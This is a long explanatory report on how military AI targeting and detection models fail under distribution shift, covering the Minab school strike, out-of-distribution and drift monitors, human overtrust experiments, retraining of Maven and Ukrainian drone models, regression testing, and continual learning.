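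The official findings remain incomplete. In May, the head of Central Command told Congress that the school was "located on an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base" and called the case "more complex than the average strike", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Amnesty International's pictures show the school on a separate, walled site. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

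By mid-October, the Pentagon had not published its own investigation. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, and that the investigation blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. "Overreliance" could refer to the staff who expected Maven to catch old data, or to something not yet public. The conclusion that no learned model misidentified the school therefore still depends on leaks and unnamed officials.

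## Can anyone tell when the model no longer fits?

Testers knew what was in the images, so they could discover that the Air Force's experimental program was overconfident. A weapon's crew in combat usually doesn't have that knowledge, so a warning that the model no longer fits has to come from the image itself, from a change across many images, or from someone finding out later what the weapon hit.

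### One unfamiliar image

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs unlike those a model trained on. The simplest method flags an image if the model gives no label a confidence score above, say, 0.7. This catches some unfamiliar images, because they tend to get lower scores than familiar ones.

The method is unreliable because of how most classifiers calculate confidence. The network gives each label i a raw score z_i, and the software converts these into shares that add up to 1:

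confidence in label i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).

Raw scores of 6 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car" give 98% confidence in "tank". So do raw scores of 1, −3 and −4, because the confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. A vehicle that resembles nothing in the training set could therefore get low raw scores for every label and still be classified as a tank with 98% confidence.

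Another approach, which Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, describe among others, measures how far an image is from the training examples. Just before its final scores, a network reduces each image to a list of numbers, h. Developers work out the average list μ_c for each label c, and a matrix C that describes how widely the training images spread around those averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new image to label c is

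(h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

If h were a single number, this would be the square of its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. The software flags the image if even the nearest label is too far away. This works only if h captures what is new about the image. If a network could learn its task without using the wheels, it might give a wheeled vehicle and a tracked one almost the same numbers.

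Developers set the threshold using familiar images, for example so that the software flags 1% of them. At 10,000 familiar images a day, that would mean about 100 false alarms. Developers can't set the threshold by the share of unfamiliar images it would catch, because they don't have those images yet.

A check on single images also can't detect prevalence shift. If civilians return to a district, each of their cars looks like the cars in the tests, so nothing in any single image would cause the software to flag it.

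### What theory allows

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study when this kind of detection is possible at all. Their detector learns from familiar examples only. If a share α of the images that arrive later are unfamiliar, its error rate is

(1 − α) × (share of familiar images it flags) + α × (share of unfamiliar images it accepts).

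If the same image could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar group, no detector can be perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be impossible even if the groups never overlap and developers can collect as many familiar examples as they like. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two groups.

Detection is easier if every unfamiliar image is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training image and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as developers add training images. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, developers can calculate in advance how many training images they need, but the number may be impractically large. Putting one image in every cell of a grid with ten steps per measurement takes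 100 images for two measurements and 10^20 for twenty.

Detectors do reasonably well on public benchmarks, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier. Those results are less reassuring in war, where an enemy may disguise a missile launcher as a civilian lorry to remove the difference the detector relies on.

### Drift across many missions

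One dark image may be a fluke, but thirty in a row suggest that conditions have changed. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that looks for such changes in images from aircraft and robots that steer by camera.

A small network learns to guess which of two images is more recent. After each mission, the software pairs one new image with an old one that it had held back, and records whether the network guesses correctly. If nothing has changed, any network will be right half the time on average. After n guesses, S of them right, the software calculates

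M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

M starts at 1. Each right guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong guess by 0.54, so its expected value stays at 1 as long as there is no shift. Luo and colleagues set the alarm to go off when M reaches 100. By Doob's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The network also keeps training on the new images, so it can learn to recognise changes that nobody expected.

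They tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The aircraft's vision model had been trained on clear mornings, and the aircraft ran off the runway as daylight faded. The monitor had been given images from mornings and afternoons, and it raised the alarm after an average of 14.45 evening images, each from a separate run. That is close to the minimum of 13, because M needs 13 right guesses in a row to reach 100. Two earlier methods needed 37.44 and 161.18 images.

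In 100 repetitions, the new monitor never missed the shift, while one earlier method missed it once and the other missed it 34 times. When there was no shift, the monitor raised two false alarms in 300 repetitions. Luo and colleagues also tested a real robot that docked by looking at a printed pattern, which they gradually covered with white strips. The monitor raised the alarm at the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed at the 30th.

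The method suits gradual changes over repeated missions. Luo and colleagues do not intend it to stop an aircraft that suddenly meets something strange. Because images from one flight aren't independent, the monitor needs at least 13 flights to raise an alarm. A large fleet could complete that many in a day, but jamming might prevent loitering munitions from sending their images back.

Small shifts may also go unnoticed. If a share p of the network's guesses are right, the logarithm of M changes by an average of p − 0.62 per image. If p is 60%, M tends to shrink and the alarm will probably never sound. Engineers could choose smaller multipliers to catch such shifts, but the monitor would then react more slowly to large ones.

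This monitor can detect prevalence shift, unlike a check on single images. Suppose the share of images that show a tank falls from 50% to 1%. A network comparing two images could guess that the one without a tank is newer, and guess at random when both or neither show a tank. It would be right 74.5% of the time, and M would typically reach 100 after about 37 images.

An alarm shows only that the images have changed, and the model may still be as accurate as before. Luo and colleagues still prefer to monitor inputs, because performance can collapse suddenly after a long, gradual change, as when a loosening bolt finally falls out.

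A military can also use stored data to estimate how quickly a model goes out of date. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald et al., 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, recommends testing a model on different segments of a dataset to estimate how fast the data lose their value, then using the result to give the model a "shelf life". The study examined malware and network intrusions, not targets. A shelf life also assumes that the world will keep changing at its past rate, but an enemy can make a model outdated suddenly by fielding a new vehicle.

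### When to hand back control

Sikar and Garcez studied how much a self-driving system's input images can shift before it should hand control to a person. They brightened or darkened frames from a driving simulator by up to 120 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, then compared the network's steering with the correct steering. The network still followed the road after a shift of 40 steps, could only just follow it at 80 and failed at 120. They therefore treated shifts of up to 40 as safe.

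On a real road, there is no unshifted copy of each frame to compare it with. Sikar and Garcez instead measured how much the new frame's distribution of colour values overlaps with that of a frame from the training data. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. They proposed that the system keep control only if the overlap is above 0.40.

The overlaps listed for twenty pairs of frames, with one frame in each pair both darkened and brightened, show how hard it is to choose such a threshold.

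| Shift in brightness | Range of overlaps | Frames below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps ("safe") | 0.26–0.72 | 14 of 40 |
| 80 steps | 0.15–0.38 | 40 of 40 |

A threshold of 0.40 catches all the larger shifts, but it makes the system hand over control in about a third of the cases that Sikar and Garcez consider safe. The ranges for the larger shifts and the safe cases overlap, so no threshold would separate them perfectly.

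Sikar and Garcez call their study a toy example. It used recorded frames, so a steering error never put the car in a worse position for the next frame. Their measure also ignores where things are in the frame, so it would still be 1 if someone turned the frame upside down.

A weapon can hand back control only if it has a working radio link and a person with enough time to act. A munition in the last seconds of its dive may have neither. The munition could break off its attack instead, but doing so is much less attractive for a system defending a ship against a missile.

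### When the images stay the same

Better engineering can't make an input monitor detect a pure change of task. The monitor calculates its alarm from the images, or from labels and scores that the model has itself calculated from the images. If the images in use have the same distribution as those in the tests, so that Q(x) = P(x), then

chance of an alarm in use = chance of an alarm in the tests = false alarm rate.

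Suppose an army starts using its truck-counting model to choose targets on the same road. A monitor that checks the model's inputs for changes, with a 1% false alarm rate, still has only a 1% chance of raising an alarm, because the inputs are the same as before. Someone who knows about the new orders has to realise that the old test results no longer apply.

### Finding out what the weapon hit

Comparing the model's output with the truth can reveal any shift that causes more errors. This includes a change of task, if the people checking use the new task's definition of an error. Suppose validation found that 2% of engagements would be wrongful, and staff investigate 100 engagements and raise the alarm if six or more were wrongful. If the model still performs as validated, they would raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If the true rate had risen to 10%, they would raise the alarm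 about 94% of the time, but if it had risen to 5%, only about 38%.

By then the wrongful strikes have already happened. Checking engagements also provides no information about the targets that the weapon missed.

In war, the truth about a strike often comes out late, if at all. For a 2021 New York Times investigation of American air strikes, reporters went through more than 1,300 documents from what they called a "hidden Pentagon archive", according to the news site Inkstick. They also visited dozens of strike sites and interviewed survivors and officials. More than seven months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its own investigation.

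Official records can also be biased. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) mentions the practice of assuming that people killed in strikes were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. If investigators uncover only one wrongful strike in ten, a true rate of 20% will be recorded as 2%, and the model in the example above would appear to be performing exactly as validated.

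### Do operators catch the mistakes?

If monitors miss a shift and the correct answers arrive late, the remaining safeguard is the person who approves the strike. Holbrook and colleagues tested how readily people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say which symbol it had carried, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile.

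The robot's opinions were random. It told participants that it could make mistakes, but they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The researchers ran the experiment with students in a laboratory and then with a larger group online.

| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
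| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed with a participant, it was right only if the participant was wrong. Participants' initial answers were right 65% of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 65% of the rounds where it disagreed. In the other half of the rounds, the robot agreed and participants nearly always kept their answers, so accuracy over all rounds fell only about half as much as the table shows.

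Following the robot was understandable given what the participants knew. They were unsure of their answers, and those who changed their minds had an average confidence of about 50%. They were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified the people as civilians. The robot's human appearance had little effect. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9% of cases when a humanoid robot gave a different answer, and in 65.1% when a plain machine displayed one in a text box.

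The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. Later experiments with military participants found much less overtrust, though they used other tasks and so are not replications.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They could then change their answer after receiving advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and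 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% of trials versus 45.1%), though this may partly reflect people's confidence in their own answers. The public survey also took place three years before the cadets' survey, so training may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

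For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers rather than the machine, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

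People may behave differently outside the laboratory. Israeli operators in Gaza reportedly approved suggestions from Lavender, a targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from the study quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

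The results conflict less than they seem to. In the easier rounds of the West Point experiment, participants could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants could check it only against their memory of a briefly shown picture. People may resist bad advice fairly well when they can check it themselves, but poorly when they can't. An operator looking at a blurred vehicle on a jammed video link is more like Holbrook's participants.

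Operators need to recognise when the machine is right as well as when it is wrong, so general suspicion of machines is not a solution. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft, as Kahn and colleagues recount. Patriot operators made the opposite mistake when they followed wrong recommendations and fired on friendly jets. They had neither enough time nor reasonable grounds to question the system, according to *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*.

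A good record can make a model's mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people follow wrong advice more often when it comes from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varies. The operators of a model that has worked well for months in one region may therefore be the least vigilant when their unit moves to another.

### Can operators know the operating conditions?

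The cadets in Kahn's experiment changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", compared with 4.6% when testing was still under way. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the tests matched the conditions of use, which the researchers could guarantee but a weapon's manufacturer often can't.

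Operators can check some conditions, such as the region, season, sensor type and viewing angle, against a list of those the model is meant to handle. But the model may not have learned to handle everything on the list. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for European roads. A driver would know not to rely on it for a Chinese sign, which is clearly outside its intended conditions. But the detector may also never have learned a rare European sign, which is within those conditions, because the training set contained too few examples.

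A list of tested conditions can also hide combinations that testers hardly covered. Five regions, four seasons, three ranges of viewing angle and four kinds of weather make 240 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 independent trials evenly across them, each combination gets about 12. Even if the model never fails in those 12 trials, they show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in that combination is below about 22%. An operator who reads that the model has passed tests in deserts, in winter, from overhead and in dust would not know whether anyone had tested it in all four at once.

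## How is a fixed model retrained and replaced?

When a military learns that a model no longer fits, it usually turns to batch retraining. Developers collect data from the new setting, label them and train a new version. They compare it with the old one, test it and release it, keeping the old version in case the new one fails. A model that learns on the weapon itself can change without waiting for a release, but it also misses the test that comes before one. Training may take only one night, but getting the right pictures, labelling them correctly and installing the new version can take much longer.

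### Collecting and labelling

A military may record huge amounts of data and still have little that developers can use. When Project Maven began, its team had access to several years of drone video, but Manson told The Wire China that the footage sat in cupboards and did not work with current systems. The team later wanted a model to find submarines, but found that the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission, according to *Point, click, destroy*. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026), a navy technology chief admits to capturing only "minuscule percentages" of it. A military that starts saving data only after a model has failed will at first have no pictures of the new conditions for retraining.

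People then have to label the pictures. Allen (2017) reported that they labelled more than 150,000 images one by one for Maven's first training sets. The Pentagon first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes wrote expletives on the images out of frustration. Commercial firms took over, with varying success, and the agency that now oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract just for labelling.

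A developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard and goes by "Walrus" gave a similar account in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). He says that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, are the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work, and he thinks good labels matter far more than a good model. Bad labels also make test scores unreliable. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will score 97%, and a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes may score higher.

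### Maven's overnight retraining

After Maven's detection scores collapsed in the Ukrainian snow in 2022, American staff gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They called Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers, demanded better algorithms and had them retrained overnight, as Manson explains in her podcast interview with Bateman.

The scores recovered, but she told The Wire China that this "took time". Both accounts can be true if a single training run took one night and the recovery required several runs, with new images in between. Kraus writes that by May, about three months after the invasion, the American unit using Maven had resolved some early technical difficulties and was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. The models may have caused only some of those difficulties, so three months is only a rough estimate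 of how long the retraining took.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. At one minute per image, labelling them would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for 20 people. The team had also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. At 10,000 images each, training 24 algorithms would take 240,000 labelled images, compared with 15 million for 1,500. Adapting an existing algorithm usually takes fewer images than training a new one, but the cut must have made fast retraining much easier.

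The tank column was a convenient but narrow source of pictures. A model learns little about a tank parked under trees from thousands of images of the same vehicles on the same road. This may partly explain why retraining did not solve the problem permanently. York (2024), in *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, described Maven's record in Ukraine as mixed two years later, when it still did poorly in bad weather.

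Retraining also depends on whoever maintains the model. Google's algorithms stayed in use after Google left Maven because another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its work for the Pentagon. A military that loses its maintainer this way can keep using the fixed model, but it may be unable to update the model without the training data, the code and people who understand both.

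### Why Ukraine prefers small models

A change in the fighting can quickly make training data obsolete. In 2022, a volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined Ukraine's defence ministry, labelled footage from fixed cameras along major roads and trained models to recognise the Russian equipment driving past. The Russians then retreated from the north, and their vehicles stopped moving freely along roads in most areas. CSIS reports that the models became much less useful and the team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at many sizes and angles.

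Avengers responded by making retraining easier. It wrote labelling rules that cover factors such as resolution and season, so that volunteers and companies would produce consistent data. It combined the results into one large dataset that developers can filter, for example by altitude and camera type. It also built a separate test set that includes tanks in unusual colours, hidden in bushes or covered by anti-drone nets.

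The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than one model for all footage. Small models also fit on the cheap chips that drones carry. Most developers start from free public models and retrain them on Ukrainian combat data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that small models are "easier to train, easier to update" and far cheaper.

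A fixed model can be retrained and replaced quickly. Zvook is a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model. They then update every listening station remotely.

Speed matters because the enemy's equipment keeps changing. The UK government says that drone technology in Ukraine evolves every six weeks on average. Suppose each change made the current model obsolete and a replacement took L weeks to arrive. The model would be up to date for a fraction

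(6 − L) / 6

of the time, which is 83% if retraining takes one week and 33% if it takes four. If it takes six weeks or more, the model is always out of date. Many changes to a drone, such as a new radio, would not affect how it looks or sounds, so the real figures should be better than this.

The drawback of small models is that each works only in a narrow range of conditions. An army with a separate model for each combination of five sectors, three types of drone, two cameras and two seasons has 60 models to test and keep current, and someone has to load the right one. If a unit moves to another sector and forgets to change its model, the move alone causes a distribution shift.

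### Sharing battlefield data

Ukraine opened its data to many more developers in January 2026, when it launched Brave1 Dataroom. Ukrainian companies can train and test their models in this secure system, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026). The Dataroom first focused on intercepting enemy drones, and its initial data included ordinary and thermal images of Russia's Shahed attack drones, according to the ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it by June.

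Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that on 12 March the defence minister said allies, too, could train their drone software on Ukrainian data. The ministry described the collection as millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Partners can train models on the videos but cannot take the videos away. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that partners therefore have to keep returning for new data to keep their models current.

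In August the ministry gave Ukrainian companies access to Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled frames (ministry announcement, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). Two weeks later, Britain signed an agreement to become the first foreign partner with access (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British companies will be able to train models there (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

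Five million frames is a lot to label, but at 30 frames a second it is only about 46 hours of video. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air collecting footage. If all of them filmed at once, they would record that much in under 20 seconds. The hard part is choosing which frames to label, since most would show empty fields or nearly duplicate other frames.

The ministry says that systems trained on these data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Like other detection rates from the war, the 70% probably leaves out targets that nobody found. It also covers only Ukraine. A British company that trains its model on this footage will have good evidence about Russian vehicles on Ukrainian farmland, but much weaker evidence about a war elsewhere. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that even in Ukraine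 the data lose value as the fighting changes.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

A new version can score higher than the old one and still fail on images that the old one got right. Such a failure is called a regression. Suppose testers run both versions on the same 10,000 images, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,200 | 300 |
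| Old version wrong | 800 | 700 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 90% because the new version corrects 800 mistakes and makes 300 new ones, a net reduction of 500. The two accuracy figures would be the same if it had corrected 500 mistakes and made no new ones, so they show only the net change.

The 300 regressions may be scattered at random or concentrated in one group. If 200 of them are pictures of buses, and the test set contains only 250 buses, the new version is better on average but dangerous to use near a bus station.

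Regressions happen because all of a model's abilities depend on the same parameters. When developers add thousands of pictures of tanks in snow, training changes the parameters to reduce the average error on the new mix of examples. A change that helps with many white scenes can lower that average even if the model no longer recognizes a few buses. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, a model trained only on new data loses much of what it could do before. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping old pictures in the training set, but some regressions will still occur. Even the fifty versions of one model that Google trained in the same way on the same data had different weaknesses.

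Testers can use a regression test to find these failures. They keep a fixed set of images from earlier conditions, run the old and new versions on it, and list every image that only the old version got right. They sort the list by type of object, season, angle and sensor. They can also set a rule in advance, for instance that no version may go into service if it mislabels more buses than the last one, however much its average accuracy has improved.

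Small groups make the results hard to read. Imagine that the two versions differ on 14 pictures of trucks in fog, and the old one was right on 12 of them. If neither version were really better in fog, the chance of a split at least this bad for the new version would be

(91 + 14 + 1) / 2^14 ≈ 0.6%.

That result could be due to chance, even though it looks like strong evidence of a regression. If testers examine 240 combinations of conditions, with 14 such pictures in each, they should expect one or two results like this by chance. They need new pictures of trucks in fog to find out whether the problem is real. A small group can also hide a regression. If the new version fails on 5% of ambulances and the test set has 20 of them, there is a 36% chance that it will get every one right.

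The test set also has to be updated. After a concept shift, such as the one with the captured tanks, a version that had learned the change would score worse on a regression test that used the old labels. Testers also need to keep some images hidden from the developers.

A new version that correctly labels everything the old one did can still behave differently in a weapon. If it tends to give higher confidence scores, the old threshold will let through more false alarms, so testers have to check the threshold again. Operators may also have learned to check for the old version's common mistakes, such as confusing tractors with tanks, but they have no experience of the new version's mistakes.

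### Installing a new version and going back

Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms had to run on old military computers that required many cybersecurity safeguards and internal checks. Her account suggests that the team cut corners wherever it could. Cloud computing has since made it easier to install software that analysts use on a network. Putting a model on a drone is still difficult because the model has to work with that drone's camera, chip and controls. According to CSIS, ZIR, a Ukrainian company that sells a targeting kit for drones, needs several weeks to a month to fit the kit to a new type of drone. Later updates for the same type should be quicker because the hardware is already in place.

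A remote update like Zvook's reaches every station at once, so a mistake in it would affect them all. Engineers can limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few units first, or by running it alongside the old one and comparing their outputs before anyone relies on it. To restore the old version, they need its parameters, its threshold and the software that prepared images for it. Drones that are out of radio contact will keep the faulty version until someone can reach them. If the surroundings have changed, the old version may be no better than the new one, and the safest choice may be to stop using the function.

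### A comparison with electronic warfare

Air forces have faced a similar problem for decades. A combat aircraft identifies enemy radars by comparing features of the signals it receives, such as frequency and pulse timing, with a library of known radars. If the enemy fields a new radar or changes how an old one transmits, the library is out of date. Intelligence staff then have to record the new signal, engineers write an entry for it and test the library in a laboratory, and ground crews load the new version between missions.

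A library entry is easier to correct than a learned model, because engineers can read it and change it without touching the other entries. The change can still cause regressions. If the new entry covers a wide range of frequencies, the aircraft may start to misidentify a friendly radar as the new threat.

Updates can be slow even when people can read the entries. The F-35 fighter relies on "mission data" files that describe the radars and other threats in a particular region. In the late 2010s, the Pentagon's operational test office reported that the tools for making these files were so cumbersome that creating, testing and verifying a new set took months. Newer tools may have shortened this. Each set also covers a whole region and several sensors, so producing one is a much bigger job than adding one drone's sound to Zvook. Still, even a military with decades of practice at updating weapons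 between missions can take months to complete a full update.

### How much testing comes before a wartime release?

The most important missing figure is how much testing a new version gets in wartime. In her interviews, Manson describes how staff collected images and had Maven's algorithms retrained in 2022, but not how many test images they used, what score a new version had to reach or who approved its release. CSIS describes Ukraine's separate test set but doesn't give a pass mark or say how long testing takes. In Hunder (2026), *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian ministry's AI centre, called the Dataroom "the place where you can understand whether your system works", but this describes its purpose, not a required test.

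An overnight schedule leaves time for a thorough regression test on old conditions. A computer that processes 30 images a second can run a new version on 10,000 stored images in less than six minutes. Evidence about the new conditions is much harder to get in one night. Testers need labelled images of those conditions that the developers did not use for training, and in the first days of a war the developers will want every image they can get. If testers keep 100 independent examples and the new version gets all of them right, its error rate could still be about 3%.

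People checked Maven's detections before passing them on, so a poor version mostly wasted their time and made them miss targets. The same release practice would be much riskier for a model that guides a weapon without such a check. That risk alone does not settle whether the extra safety of a longer test would justify leaving soldiers with an outdated model.

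## What happens if a weapon keeps learning in use?

DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) called the usual way of updating a system, taking it offline and retraining it on a larger dataset, "a long and arduous process". A drone's model that keeps learning in use could start adapting during its first flight over snow, but nobody would have tested the new parameters.

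### Labels, rewards and guesses

All of this learning consists of one small step, repeated many times. If θ_n stands for the parameters after n updates and L for the error on the latest batch of images, the next parameters are

θ_(n+1) = θ_n − η · ∇L(θ_n).

The gradient ∇L shows how quickly the error L would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Developers stop taking these steps before they release a fixed model. A weapon that learns in use continues them, and the result depends largely on how it calculates L without a developer to supply the right answers.

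Labels are the safest basis for further learning, but they often arrive long after the images. *Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019) describes a design for commercial systems that includes a separate component to match late labels with the right inputs. After an air strike, the correct label may take months to arrive, or may never arrive.

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that a program that still receives a reward signal after release should keep learning from it and should time its own updates without human intervention. This could work for flying, because a drone can measure how closely it held its course, but its sensors cannot measure whether a truck it destroyed was a lawful target.

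Without labels or rewards, a model can still train on its own outputs, which researchers call test-time adaptation. According to *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026), most methods minimise entropy, a measure of how undecided the outputs are. If p is the model's confidence that an object is a tank and 1 − p its confidence that it is a bus, the entropy is

H = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p).

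It is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Let z be the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A step that reduces the entropy changes z by

η · z · p · (1 − p).

z is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below 0.5, and in both cases the step moves z further from zero. The formula doesn't contain the true label, so a model that is 60% confident that a bus is a tank becomes more confident. The method can still improve accuracy overall, because the model uses the same parameters for every image. If most of its guesses are right, strengthening them may also correct some of the wrong ones.

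### How new training overwrites old skills

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and its error is (θ − 2)² in summer and (θ − 5)² in winter. Summer training sets θ to 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each winter update moves θ a fifth of the remaining distance to 5. After ten updates, θ is about 4.7. The winter error has fallen from 9 to 0.1, but the summer error has risen from 0 to 7.2.

This is called catastrophic forgetting. The winter images contain no information about summer, so the updates can undo the summer training. If developers trained on equal numbers of summer and winter images, θ would settle at 3.5, with an error of 2.25 in each season. A real network has millions of parameters and can often do well in both seasons, but only if its training preserves the old skill. Including old images in the training can help, but a small drone may not have room to store them.

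Researchers have reduced forgetting in radar target recognition. In *IncSAR*, Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2024) taught a system the MSTAR vehicle types in stages, without letting it reuse images of earlier types. They trained two networks on the first group of vehicles and then froze them. For each later type, the system stored only a typical pattern of the networks' outputs. Its accuracy averaged 99.63%, with a performance drop of 0.33%. They call this drop an 89% improvement on existing methods, which implies that the drop with those methods was about 3%.

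The test was easy in some ways because people supplied correct labels and every vehicle stood on similar grass. Freezing the networks also limits what the system can learn. If their outputs do not capture what distinguishes a new vehicle, storing a typical pattern of those outputs will not help much.

### DARPA's learning machines

DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) announced Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a four-year programme to build systems that learn from new situations. The learning was to stay within limits "that the system cannot override", and DARPA also wanted ways to monitor a system and intervene. DARPA's programme page, *L2M*, adds the aim of learning during tasks "without forgetting previous learning". The programme is now complete.

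*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of five systems, all in simulation. One searched homes for objects, one recognised objects from a drone, one drove cars and motorcycles, one explored open terrain and one played the strategy game StarCraft II. The testers gave each system a series of tasks and checked its earlier skills between tasks.

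In tests of 18 configurations on five measures, 52 of the 90 results met the threshold for lifelong learning. A table caption in the same paper gives 45 of 85. Thirteen configurations met the threshold for using one task to get a head start on another, but only three met the threshold for retaining old skills. The retention threshold was strict, because any forgetting counted as failure, and some failures were small. The home-search system's retention score, where zero means no forgetting, rose from −60 to +4 over three versions, though the final score was too variable to rule out some forgetting.

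The drone system met all five thresholds. It learned to recognise emergency vehicles and traffic equipment at different times of day. However, it identifies each task from its context, so the tasks have to look sufficiently different from one another. It would have no such cue in the captured-tank example.

Protecting old skills more strongly did not always preserve them better. The driving system's developers suspected that strong protection was preserving half-learned skills that then hindered the system. When they cut the strength of one protective mechanism to a tenth, the retention score rose from −2.7 to +0.3, although this could be due to chance. But the system became less than half as efficient at learning.

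Baker and colleagues also planned to measure how quickly a system recovers an old skill when a task returns, but the measure proved problematic, partly because some systems never recovered sufficiently. A military therefore can't assume that a drone that has adapted to a city will quickly regain its desert skills when it goes back.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, even with correct labels. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of new images right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

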